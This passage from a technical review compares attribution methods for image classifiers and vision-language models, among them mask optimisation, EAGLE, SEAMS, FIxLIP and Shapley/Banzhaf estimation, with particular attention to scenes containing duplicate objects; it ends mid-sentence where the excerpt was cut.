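The sets per image apparently include overlapping ones, so these counts aren't comparable with the numbers of separate sets in VGG.

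Swin-T has about 24 times as many such subsets as ResNet-50. Part of this difference may come from the size of Swin-T's sets, because each extra patch doubles the number of possible subsets. A set of 7 patches has 126 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of 14 has 16,382, so a few large sets can dominate the average.

A comparison of two ConvNeXt variants largely avoids this problem. Both had 9.3 sufficient sets per image, averaging 6.5 or 6.6 patches each. The variant with layer normalisation, which rescales activations across channels, had 3,090 subsets that kept half the confidence. The variant with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, had 673. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong activations dominate the prediction.

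The two DeiT-S models show the contrast between the two behaviours most clearly. Training DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network gave it more and smaller sufficient sets, and far fewer subsets that kept half the confidence. But ConvNeXt-T showed both behaviours, with many small sufficient sets and thousands of subsets that kept half the confidence.

Jiang and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Many VLM image encoders are transformers with layer normalisation, which suggests compositional behaviour, but they are trained differently from the classifiers, and a language model also affects the answer. Someone would have to count subsets in a VLM to find out whether it behaves compositionally.

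### Optimising a mask for a generative VLM

Beam search takes a lot of computation on a fine grid. Mask optimisation instead gives every pixel or small region an adjustable degree of visibility and uses the model's gradients to improve all of these values together.

Early search methods looked for a small region whose removal lowered the score. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, this can produce adversarial masks, which disrupt the prediction without covering all the evidence for it. A later method, iGOS++, also requires the score to stay high when only the selected region is visible. In a classifier trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, iGOS++ sometimes highlighted printed characters at the edge of the image. The characters alone could produce a COVID-19 prediction, even with the chest blurred.

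Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++ to generative VLMs. For a region R, their method minimises:

Loss = f(image with R blurred) − f(image with only R visible) + penalties on R

Here f is the total log-probability of the answer words that depend on the image, as described in the first section. The penalties favour small regions with smooth edges. An extra smooth penalty fades away during the optimisation, which makes the optimisation less likely to settle on a poor solution early on. Using one mask for both terms took 7.4 seconds per example, compared with 19.1 for separate masks, and gave only slightly worse scores.

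#### Differences between model families

Xing and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-OneVision, which reads the image at several resolutions, and Cambrian, which combines four image encoders. They first excluded questions that any of the models could answer without much help from the image, which left 34% to 47% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The results therefore don't show how the models behave on the excluded questions.

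Cambrian's maps tended to cover more of the scene than LLaVA-OneVision's, which highlighted smaller details. LLaVA-OneVision wrongly answered "yellow" when asked about the colour of a flower, and its map highlighted the pistil at the centre instead of the petals.

The researchers describe Cambrian as more compositional and LLaVA-OneVision as more disjunctive, but they judged this from how the maps look. One mask per answer can't show whether another region would also have been enough, or how quickly the score falls as parts of the region are removed. Counting subsets, as Jiang and colleagues did, would be a better test.

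A larger language model made little visible difference to the maps. LLaVA-OneVision's deletion area was 0.313 with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, 0.305 with 7 billion and 0.304 with 72 billion. Changing the image encoder had a larger effect. With the same 7-billion-parameter language model, the deletion area was 0.366 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.474 for Mini-Gemini, which handles high-resolution images differently.

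A significance test gave p = 0.0008 for the vision architecture and p = 0.121 for the size of the language model. The paper doesn't say which quantity it tested, and a p-value of 0.121 doesn't prove that size has no effect. The deletion areas aren't direct evidence of which parts of the image a model relies on, because two models can have the same area while relying on different parts.

The maps also differed greatly from maps of where people look. On photographs with recorded human attention, the maps for LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision had a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the human maps. In a separate review of 100 examples, models sometimes answered correctly when the map highlighted a region that seemed irrelevant, and sometimes answered incorrectly when it highlighted the relevant one. A map that looks wrong to a person may therefore still describe the model correctly.

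### EAGLE: adding one region at a time

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, presented EAGLE, a search method for generative VLMs that needs only the model's output probabilities. It divides the image into irregular regions of similar pixels, 64 in the main captioning experiment. For a set of regions S and one word or token of the answer, it calculates:

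F(S) = v(S) + [1 − v(D without S)]

The first term is high if S alone is enough for the model to produce the token. The second is high if the model can't produce the token without S. For an answer of several tokens, EAGLE adds up the values.

EAGLE builds its ranking greedily. It calculates F for every region on its own and keeps the best one, then tries each remaining region together with it, and continues until it has ranked them all. For N regions this takes:

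N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2 evaluations

With 64 regions, that is 2,080 evaluations. The paper counts each evaluation as one model call, but F needs the output for two images, one showing only S and one with S removed, so the model may have to process twice as many images.

The sum of the two terms, F, helps when an image contains duplicate objects. Suppose that either of two dogs is enough for a score of 1. One dog alone gives F = 1 and the lawn alone gives F = 0, so EAGLE picks a dog first. Adding the second dog raises F to 2, because the rest of the image then has no dog, while adding the lawn leaves F at 1. With only the sufficiency term, the second dog and the lawn would tie.

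The advantage disappears when the image has three interchangeable dogs. After EAGLE has picked dog A, adding dog B leaves F at 1 because dog C alone is still enough for the prediction. Adding the lawn also leaves F at 1, so F doesn't show at this step which of the two matters.

#### Results and running time

On image captions, EAGLE had better insertion and deletion areas than the mask optimisation of Xing and colleagues, but took much longer:

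| Model and method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Time per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, mask optimisation | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 s | 48 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 s | 16 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, mask optimisation | 0.560 | 0.507 | 63 s | 97 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 436 s | 18 GB |
| InternVL3.5 4B, mask optimisation | 0.627 | 0.573 | 40 s | 61 GB |
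| InternVL3.5 4B, EAGLE | 0.767 | 0.465 | 804 s | 12 GB |

EAGLE uses less memory because it doesn't calculate gradients. Its advantage in insertion and deletion scores was smaller on questions about images. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, it improved the insertion area by 4% and the deletion area by 3% over the best alternative.

EAGLE's objective uses almost the same quantities as these two measures, an issue covered in the section on testing attributions. The pointing game is a more independent check. For objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned in its captions, EAGLE's highest-scoring point fell inside the object's box in 81% of cases, compared with 66% for mask optimisation. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 77 objects (62 hits against 51), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

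*PhaseWin* (2026) describes a method to reduce the computation that greedy search requires. It discards weak candidates in phases and re-evaluates only a small group of the remaining ones, instead of testing every region again at each step. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), the method still falls short of full greedy search mostly in cases that are sensitive to how the image is divided into regions.

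#### Correcting wrong answers by removing regions

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to study wrong yes/no answers about whether an object was in a photograph. When a model wrongly answered "Yes", EAGLE ranked the regions by their effect on the correct answer, "No". The researchers then removed the regions that made "No" less likely until the model gave that answer.

When limited to removing at most 10% of the regions, EAGLE corrected about twice as many answers as the best alternative for each of the three models. In one example, InternVL3.5 overlooked a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised it after the researchers removed the head of the fork. In another, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard.

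A corrected answer doesn't prove that the removed region caused the mistake. The search tries many combinations of patches to find ones that favour the correct answer, so it may find a mask that works for another reason. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL first answered that a photograph didn't contain a truck. After the removal it answered "Yes", but described the truck as partly hidden by a large black shape that seemed to have been edited into the photograph. The mask itself may therefore have influenced the answer.

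EAGLE also requires the correct answer in advance. It can help explain a known error, but it doesn't detect new ones.

#### Measuring reliance on language

To identify words that follow mainly from the preceding text, EAGLE records a word's probability as it uncovers the regions in ranked order:

Image influence = Σ (probability after r regions − lowest probability at any step)

The sum runs over all steps r. A low value is supposed to mean that the word depends mostly on language, and a high value that it depends on the image. Comparing only a blank image with the full one can miss an influence, because the probability may rise and then fall. For example, if the probability of "dog" after each of four steps is 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the influence is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.3. If the probability is also 0.3 for a blank image, comparing only the blank and full images gives zero.

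The formula can underestimate how much a word depends on the image, because it excludes the blank image when finding the lowest probability. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.1 for a blank image, rises to 0.9 when the first region is added, and stays there. The influence is then zero, although the word depends heavily on the image. Including the blank image would fix this. The sum also grows with the number of regions, so comparisons between images should use an average instead.

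The algorithm in the paper's supplement uses a different formula, which adds up how far each probability falls below the highest one. This formula gives a low score to a word whose probability rises early and stays high, while the formula above usually gives such a word a high score. Anyone using the score needs to know which version the software calculates.

A related problem is that methods that rank image regions and words together tend to place the image regions too low. To correct this, *Tracing the Evidence* uses changes in the probability of the answer to estimate how much the image and the text each contribute, and rescales the two sets of scores accordingly.

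### SEAMS: preserving the model's output

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, presented SEAMS, which optimises a mask to preserve an output of an image encoder. The output can be the probability of a class, the vector for the whole image or the vectors for all the patches. The method minimises:

Loss = average squared change in the output + 2α

Here α controls how much of the image stays visible. SEAMS assigns each pixel a positive number, rescales the numbers so that their average is α, and caps them at 1. Making one pixel more visible therefore makes the others less visible, and most pixels end up either almost fully visible or almost fully hidden.

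SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mix of a blurred version of the photograph and a distractor, which is a rotated, distorted and recoloured copy. The distractor makes it harder to preserve the output using only the colours and textures that survive blurring. SEAMS also shifts, crops and recolours the combined image slightly during the optimisation so that the mask doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. A typical run takes 2,000 steps and about 40 seconds.

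The resulting mask isn't a minimal sufficient set as defined earlier, because it balances size against accuracy instead of meeting a fixed threshold. It can also depend heavily on the fill. For a photograph of a spaniel, the selected pixels gave the correct class a probability of 0.93 with a blurred background but 0.34 with a grey one, so they were enough only when combined with the rough colours and shapes that the blur left around them.

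#### Different masks for different architectures

Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS on a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny) and compared the masks that preserved the class probability. Masks from repeated runs on the same model overlapped by about 0.6 (shared area divided by total area), compared with 0.13 for masks from different models. The researchers conclude that the architectures rely on different evidence.

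The low overlap between the two models' masks could be due to the masks' small size, so it doesn't show that each model needs different evidence. In a smaller set of ten images, the average budget for the class probability was less than 2% of the image for both models. Two masks of that size can cover different parts of the same dog's head without overlapping. Repeated runs could agree because they all start from the same uniform mask and differ only in their random distortions, so their agreement doesn't prove that a model has only one sufficient region.

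Trędowicz and colleagues also tested each model's masks on the other model, keeping the 10% of pixels that the mask ranked highest and filling in the rest from their surroundings:

| Pixels chosen by | Class probability in ViT-S/16 | Class probability in ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS on ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random selection | 51.6% | 43.9% |

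The pixels chosen for ConvNeXt-Tiny worked about as well for ViT-S/16 as the pixels chosen for ViT-S/16. This suggests that both models can use much of the same evidence, even though the optimisation selects different parts of it. But random pixels also did well, because they are scattered evenly enough for the filling procedure to reconstruct much of the photograph. The test is therefore weaker evidence for the value of the selected regions than the percentages suggest.

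The experiments included image encoders but no generative VLMs. When a photograph contains several objects of the same kind, SEAMS often selects only one or a few of them (see the section on repeated objects).

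## Random masking and the estimation of Shapley and Banzhaf values

A search finds particular sets of patches, and the result depends on where the search starts and which sets it tests. Shapley and Banzhaf values instead average a patch's effect on the model's score over every possible set of the other patches. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so computing the values exactly would take 2⁵⁷⁶ masked images. Researchers therefore run the model on a random sample of these images and estimate the values from the scores.

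An exact calculation is possible when there are only a few players, as game theory calls the units that can be present or absent. *Tracing the Evidence* uses two, the whole image and the whole text of the prompt. Suppose that removing the image lowers the log-probability of the answer by 3, removing the text lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 5. The image's Shapley value is then (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the text's is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the image gets 40% of the credit. The calculation would take 128 model runs for seven objects and about a million for 20.

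### Fitting a formula to random masks

The experimenter draws random masks, records the model's score for each one, and fits a simple formula to the results:

Predicted score of S = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum covers the visible regions and the second covers all pairs of visible regions. The fitted coefficients minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. For Banzhaf values, a mask with s of the d regions visible has the weight pˢ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ˢ. Masks drawn by keeping each region with probability p already occur in these proportions and need no further weighting. Another set of weights gives Shapley values.

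Suppose an image contains two dogs, and either one is enough for a score of 1. The four masks then score 0, 1, 1 and 1. With p = 1/2 and no pair term, the best fit has a constant of 1/4 and a coefficient of 1/2 for each dog, which is that dog's Banzhaf value. This fit predicts 0.25 with no dogs, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, so it is off by 0.25 on every mask. Adding the pair term makes the fit exact, with the coefficients given in the theory section.

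With many regions, the sample may miss the masks that change the score. If a photograph shows ten dogs and any one is enough, only masks that hide all ten lower the score. At p = 1/2, an average of one mask in 1,024 does this. An experimenter who draws 1,000 masks has a 38% chance of never drawing such a mask, in which case every dog gets a value of exactly zero.

### FIxLIP: masking the image and the text together

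FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, masks text tokens as well as patches, so a pair coefficient can link a word to a patch. In a photograph of an elephant with a small bird, for example, the word "bird" interacted positively with the patch containing the bird. In another example, the strongest interaction was between the word piece "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar".

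FIxLIP hides image patches by setting them to zero after CLIP's colour normalisation, which amounts to filling them with a flat average colour. It hides text tokens by masking attention, and always keeps the text's start and end markers visible.

A high p keeps most of the image visible. CLIP ViT-B/32 divides an image into 7 by 7 patches. At p = 0.7, an average of 34 of the 49 patches are visible, and fewer than half are visible in under 0.2% of masks. Shapley values, by contrast, give the same total weight to each possible number of visible patches, so about half of the weight goes to images that are mostly hidden.

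#### Pairing every masked image with every masked text

Because a contrastive encoder processes the image and the text separately, FIxLIP can encode masked images and masked texts once each, then calculate the similarity of every image-text pair. With the default settings, a budget of 2²¹ scores and a caption of ten tokens, it encodes 7,096 images and 296 texts. These 7,392 encodings yield about 2.1 million scores.

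The scores are not independent, because each masked text appears in thousands of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimated fitting error is still correct on average, and they give limits for its variance. In this example, the variance lies between what 2.1 million independent scores would give and what 284 would give. Since 284 is close to the number of masked texts, a large number of scores can be misleading if most of them come from reusing a few hundred texts.

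The pairing made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. It is not known whether the weights for Shapley interactions can be split between image and text in the same way, so Baniecki and colleagues estimated those interactions from 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) scores, which took about as long as 2²¹ scores with the pairing. The pairing doesn't work for generative VLMs, because their language models process the image and the question together and every combination needs its own run.

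The number of coefficients is a further obstacle. For CLIP ViT-B/16, FIxLIP reduces the 25,425 pairs to 2,556 by first estimating single-token values and then fitting interactions only among the 72 highest-ranked tokens. Another option is to fit only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one word. Ranking tokens first is risky for scenes with duplicates, because interchangeable objects can have small individual values and the ranking may discard the patches whose negative interaction would reveal the duplication.

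#### Results on COCO and ImageNet

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on the 1,000 COCO image-caption pairs that the model scored as most similar. FIxLIP had better insertion and deletion curves than the single-region methods. It also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient-based methods missed. Explanations fitted at p = 0.7 worked best when less than half of the input was missing, and those fitted at p = 0.3 worked best when more was missing. When each was tested on the other's masks, the p = 0.7 explanation did much better than the p = 0.3 one, which supports choosing a high p.

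For ImageNet, they joined four photographs of different things, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image and paired it with a text naming one to four of them. An interaction counted as correct if it was positive between a word and its own photograph, or negative between a word and one of the other photographs. The score is the correct share of the total interaction strength, and random explanations get 0.25. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32:

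| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients, single regions) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| XCLIP (gradients, word-patch pairs only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

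The single-region methods were bound to do worse as the text named more objects, because they give each patch one number for the whole text and so can't match the banana patches to "banana" and the cat patches to "cat". The column for one object is the fairer comparison, and FIxLIP leads Shapley values by 0.13 in that column.

XCLIP did best with two or more objects but poorly on the COCO curves, probably because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within the image. The setting p = 0.7 is not always the best. On CLIP ViT-B/16, p = 0.5 scored 0.80 to 0.81, while p = 0.7 scored 0.75 to 0.78.

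These methods take far more computation than a gradient map, which takes about a second. The experiments ran for about 16 days on a cluster with 16 A100 GPUs.

#### A medical extension

Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, applied FIxLIP to a contrastive encoder for medical images. The encoder's tokeniser splits "saddle embolus" into the tokens "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", so masking one of them leaves a meaningless fragment. Their extension, ParseFIxLIP, uses a grammar parser to group the tokens into words or phrases, then hides or shows each group as a whole.

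One experiment compared several ways of grouping pieces of the input on radiology images with captions, using 50,000 masks. For captions under ten words, grouping by grammatical structure gave an area between the insertion and deletion curves of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for ungrouped pieces. This difference was much smaller than the variation between examples, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34 respectively. For captions over 30 words, ungrouped pieces did slightly better.

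Grouping had its clearest advantage in adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises formulas with many coefficients. It reduced long captions to fewer than 15 units and kept the fit stable, while adjusted R² was negative in two cases when the pieces were kept separate. Rymarski and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of coefficients. But over 50,000 masks, a penalty for even 2,500 coefficients would increase the unexplained share by only about 5%. If the calculation used all the masks, the penalty alone can't explain the negative values.

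### A patchwise game for generative models

Each score from a generative VLM requires a full model run, so the number of masks has to be much smaller. In *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 masks per image. They divided the image into a 12 by 12 grid of squares, each as large as four of LLaVA-1.5's own patches, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer under each mask.

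They then trained a small two-layer neural network to predict this probability from the list of visible squares. This network is fast enough to evaluate the many additional subsets needed for Shapley values. One explanation took about 150 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 200 seconds for the 13B version on four RTX 4090 GPUs.

The resulting values describe the small network, so they are only as accurate as its predictions for masks that weren't run through LLaVA. The 144 squares form 10,296 pairs, and 1,000 scores can't determine that many interactions independently. Fitting every pair of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches would take at least 166,177 scores, or roughly seven hours per image at the same speed.

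#### Regions marked by people

To compare the maps with human judgement, Zhu and colleagues asked 60 people with at least master's-level training in computer science or statistics to answer questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" For each answer, they marked the three squares that had most influenced it. Each person could do up to 100 tasks, and together they produced 6,000 annotations. The final dataset contains the 891 images that more than four people had marked, each with the three squares that received the most votes.

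The highest-ranked square in the Shapley maps was on average 0.9 to 1.1 squares from the nearest human choice, depending on the model. For LVLM-Interpret, an earlier tool that visualises a model's attention, the distance was 3.5 to 3.7 squares. A second measure is the smallest distance between any of the map's top three squares and any human choice. This measure is lenient because two of the three squares can be completely wrong without affecting the result.

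Participants could skip an image if the object was missing or if so many squares were relevant that they couldn't choose three. The dataset therefore probably contains few large objects and few scenes with many similar objects. As with the pointing game, the model may also have used regions other than the ones people marked.

Some maps did help explain mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a car, its map highlighted a truck, and when it wrongly reported a dining table, the map highlighted an office desk. When it missed a remote control in a woman's hand, the map highlighted her wrist.

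For questions about objects absent from the photograph, the maps were scattered over the whole image. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model examines the entire scene before answering "No". But if covering any one square leaves the "No" unchanged, all the true Shapley values are close to zero, and a map scaled to its own highest value would mostly show sampling noise. Repeating the estimate with new masks would distinguish the two explanations, because noise would produce a different pattern each time.

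### PixelSHAP: masking whole objects

PixelSHAP, the method behind Goldshmidt's comparison of mask shapes, reduces the number of players by masking whole objects. One program finds the objects in a photograph and another outlines them. A third model converts the VLM's answer under each mask into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between this vector and that of the original answer. The method therefore works with commercial models that return only text, but the score may also fall when the model gives the same answer in different words.

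PixelSHAP takes about 17 seconds per image with LLaVA-1.5, 28 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 53 with GPT-4o and 74 with Llama 3.2 Vision. With the best of the three mask shapes compared earlier, it gave the top rank to the object GPT-4o had named in 50% to 67% of cases. Choosing the object nearest the centre of the photograph was right in 37% of cases, and choosing the largest was right in 23%. The advantage was smaller when the top three objects were counted. PixelSHAP's top three included the named object in 83% to 89% of cases, and the three objects nearest the centre included it in 76%.

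PixelSHAP is fast because it hides each object alone and then adds only a few random combinations. Goldshmidt justifies this with a 92% correlation between the effects of single removals and exact Shapley values, a figure from earlier work on text prompts. Single removals can be misleading when a photograph contains duplicate objects. If either of two dogs is enough to produce the prediction, hiding one has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of 1/2. For a photograph with six objects, testing all 64 combinations would avoid this problem.

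### Collective contributions in object detectors

The regions with the highest individual values don't always form the best group. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a duck on the sea. Three existing methods highlighted only the duck, although the sea was also informative for the classifier.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) extended the idea to object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. Its method, VX-CODE, explains one box at a time. After masking, it multiplies each new box's overlap with the original box by the similarity of their class probabilities, and takes the highest product as the score.

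VX-CODE builds its ranking greedily, either by adding patches to an empty image or by removing them from the full one. When it adds patches, the total gain from the chosen set B and a new patch i is:

v(B with i) − v(∅) = gain of B alone + gain of i alone + interaction of B and i

The gain of B, the set of patches already chosen, is the same for every candidate, so VX-CODE picks the patch with the highest sum of its own gain and its interaction with B. A patch that is useless alone can therefore be picked if it helps in combination with B.

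The first step can still fail if no single patch is informative on its own when added to an empty image. In an image of a banana, adding one patch at a time missed the important patches early on, while adding two or three at a time found them. To limit computation, the method combines only the 30 most promising patches, which gives 435 pairs per step, and returns to single patches once it has ranked a tenth of the image.

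Yamauchi and colleagues state that they don't aim to approximate Shapley values with VX-CODE. On 100 detections, VX-CODE had better insertion and deletion curves than Shapley values estimated from 200 samples, partly because it chooses each patch by the same score that these curves measure.

A more informative experiment used a detector that had learned to rely on an irrelevant marker. Yamauchi and colleagues marked each labelled object in seven classes, such as dog and bus, with a small square outside the top right corner of its bounding box. About 70% of the training data contained these markers. In the rest, the objects had neither markers nor labels, so the detector learned to treat unmarked objects as background. Its average precision was 83.4 on test images with markers and 34.7 on images without, so many detections depended on both the object and the marker.

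VX-CODE highlighted both the dog and the marker, while D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, highlighted mainly the marker. For dogs, VX-CODE had an insertion area of 0.840, against 0.690 for D-RISE. But D-RISE had the better deletion area, 0.014 against 0.040, because removing the marker alone was enough to stop the detection. D-RISE probably highlighted mainly the marker because one hidden patch can remove all of it, whereas a partly hidden dog still looks like a dog.

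### How the choice of units changes the values

Fixed patches, superpixels (irregular regions of similar pixels) and segmented objects divide the same image into different players. The theory section showed that merging two of three dogs into one player changes the values. Splitting one dog can raise or lower them, depending on how the model uses the dog's parts.

Suppose again that either of two dogs is enough for a score of 1, and that the grid separates dog A's head from its body while dog B stays whole. The table gives the Shapley values for three ways in which the model might recognise dog A, with Banzhaf values at p = 1/2 for comparison:

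| How the model recognises dog A | Head of A | Body of A | Dog A in total | Dog B | Banzhaf: A in total | Banzhaf: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A not split | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Head or body is enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Needs both head and body | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Uses only the head | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second row, two of the three interchangeable players are parts of dog A, so dog A gets two-thirds of the credit. In the third row, dog B gets the credit unless both parts of dog A come before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so dog A gets one-third. Dog A's Shapley share can therefore differ between two models that treat the unsplit dogs identically.

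The same effect can raise or lower a larger object's share of the credit on a patch grid. If dog A covers 12 patches, dog B covers 4, and any one patch is enough, the first patch to appear belongs to A in 12 out of 16 cases, so A gets 3/4 of the credit. If the model needs every patch of a dog to recognise it, the smaller dog is usually complete first, and the shares reverse to 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. Neither result means that the model responds more strongly to one of the dogs.

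Some researchers choose their units to reduce such effects. VX-CODE uses a grid of 24 by 24 patches for objects that cover up to 1% of the image and 8 by 8 for those covering more than 20%. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) describes a similar adjustment for speech recognition from audio and video. In one model, the audio encoder produces 50 vectors per second and the video encoder 25, so the experimenters hide two audio vectors together for each video vector. Otherwise the audio would get extra credit for being divided more finely.

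Segmentation requires choices too. Captum's *Image Segment Attribution for Multi-Modal LLMs* compares the 14 segments described in the first section with a grid of 20 rectangles on the same photograph of a car. The segments follow the visible boundaries of parts such as the car's body, windows and wheels, so even with segments the car is several players. Someone who wants one value for the car has to merge its segments before running the experiment, because the Shapley values of the parts don't generally add up to the Shapley value of the whole car.

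The choice of units also determines whether any sampled mask hides a whole object. If two dogs each cover 6 of CLIP's 49 patches and each patch is kept with probability p = 0.7, a mask hides all of dog A with probability 0.3⁶, or in about 5 of FIxLIP's 7,096 masked images. It hides both dogs with probability 0.3¹², or about once in two million masks, so the estimate of the model's output without either dog is extrapolated from images in which parts of them are still visible. If each dog is a single player instead, 9% of the masks hide both.

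## Scenes with several instances of the same object

Leave-one-out drops, Shapley values and sufficient sets disagree most when a photograph shows several objects of the same kind. The main removal experiments on generative VLMs excluded such photographs. Neo and colleagues kept only images with one instance of the target object, to select simple scenes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did the same because a request for the box around "the dog" has several correct answers when there are several dogs. Their photographs contain many objects, but only one of the category in the question. The large drops in both studies therefore apply only to objects that are the only one of their kind in the photograph.

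### Maps of strawberries and monitors

Trędowicz and colleagues give fourteen examples of ImageNet photographs with repeated objects, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. For each, they compare a SEAMS mask with a map from DAVE, a gradient-based method for Vision Transformers. DAVE highlights all the instances, while SEAMS usually keeps one or a few.

The SEAMS optimisation may leave out further instances of an object because including them would increase the loss. Suppose that one strawberry covers 3% of the image and on its own gives the class a probability of 0.97, compared with 1 for the full photograph. The squared error is 0.0009 and the penalty on the mask's size is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. Keeping another strawberry of the same size might raise the probability to 0.98, which would lower the error by 0.0005 but add 0.06 to the penalty, so the total loss would rise.

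A strawberry missing from the mask may support the prediction as well as the one SEAMS kept. A simple check would be to cover the selected strawberry and run the optimisation again. If the new mask selects another strawberry and preserves the prediction equally well, the photograph contains at least two regions that can support it. Trędowicz and colleagues don't report such a test, or how often the selected object changes between runs on these scenes.

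The examples also don't prove that one strawberry is enough on its own, because the other strawberries remain as red blobs in the blurred background that SEAMS uses.

The DAVE maps need similar care. Trędowicz and colleagues write that such methods highlight every instance because each one individually influences the prediction, but that influence can be tiny. In the theory section's model, which starts at log-odds of −3 and adds 4 for each dog, the gradient of the probability with respect to either dog's visibility is 4 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.03, when both dogs are visible. If the software rescales the map to its own highest value, both dogs appear at full brightness, and they would do so even if the gradient were a thousand times smaller. The map therefore shows that the dogs have equal influence, but not how large that influence is.

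### Two highlighted objects that were not duplicates

Two objects highlighted on a map may not be duplicates, even if removing either one changes nothing. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) provides an example. Its method generates images that give a classifier a chosen level of confidence, so it can help find confident mistakes. The paper applies it to a classifier for CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid shapes.

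In one scene, the classifier wrongly predicted one sphere. The gradient-based map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but the prediction stayed the same when Booth and colleagues removed either one. The cause was a grey cone that the map had barely highlighted. The training data contained no cones, and the classifier misclassified this one as a sphere.

Removing the red cone and the blue cylinder together would have distinguished between the two explanations. The prediction should change if the objects were interchangeable evidence and stay the same if the map was wrong. Interchangeable evidence was already unlikely, because a classifier that misclassified both highlighted objects as spheres should have predicted two spheres, not one.

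Removing every object in turn, without relying on a map, worked better. In another scene, with three cylinders and two spheres, the classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube. Removing a shiny red cylinder at the front lowered this to 29.0%, the largest effect of any single object. The map had also highlighted this cylinder. Because CLEVR scenes are computer-generated, the experimenter can redraw a scene without an object instead of filling the hole left by removing it.

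### An image joined to its own copy

*Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) describes an extreme case of duplication, a dataset in which every image consists of two identical pictures side by side. One classifier uses only the left half and another uses only the right half. They give the same answer on every image, so measuring accuracy on this dataset cannot distinguish them, but a correct attribution map highlights the left half for the first classifier and the right half for the second.

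Covering the left half distinguishes these two classifiers, because the first then fails and the other is unaffected. A classifier that uses whichever half is visible would still work with either half covered. As the theory section explained, masked images can't show whether it normally uses both halves or uses one and switches to the other only when the first is covered.

When a photograph shows two dogs, nothing in the image determines which one a model uses, so two VLMs could answer "Yes" equally often while relying on different dogs. Żołna and colleagues note that equally good classifiers are unlikely to use completely separate pixels in ordinary images. A photograph of two dogs falls between ordinary images and images where separate regions provide identical evidence, since the dogs provide similar evidence but differ in size, pose and visibility.

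Their solution was to look for all the pixels that any good classifier could use. They trained a network to produce masks that confuse many versions of a classifier, saved at different points in its training, while the classifier kept learning to recognise the masked images. This network's error rate in locating objects on ImageNet was 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for a mask network trained against one fixed classifier.

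This differs from ablation because it finds evidence present in the image whether or not a particular model uses it. The test also provides little information about repeated objects. Żołna and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each mask and counted a success if the box around it matched any one of the annotated boxes. A method that found only one of five dogs could therefore be counted as a success.

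### One object in two views

Duplication has been measured in InternVL-3.5, although the duplicate is a second view of the same object. The model divides the image into high-resolution tiles (the local view) and also reads a smaller copy of the whole image (the global view). The image encoder processes the tiles and the copy separately, so replacing an object's tokens in one view leaves its tokens in the other unchanged when they enter the language model.

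Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens in either view or in both. Their results give a complete table for two regions:

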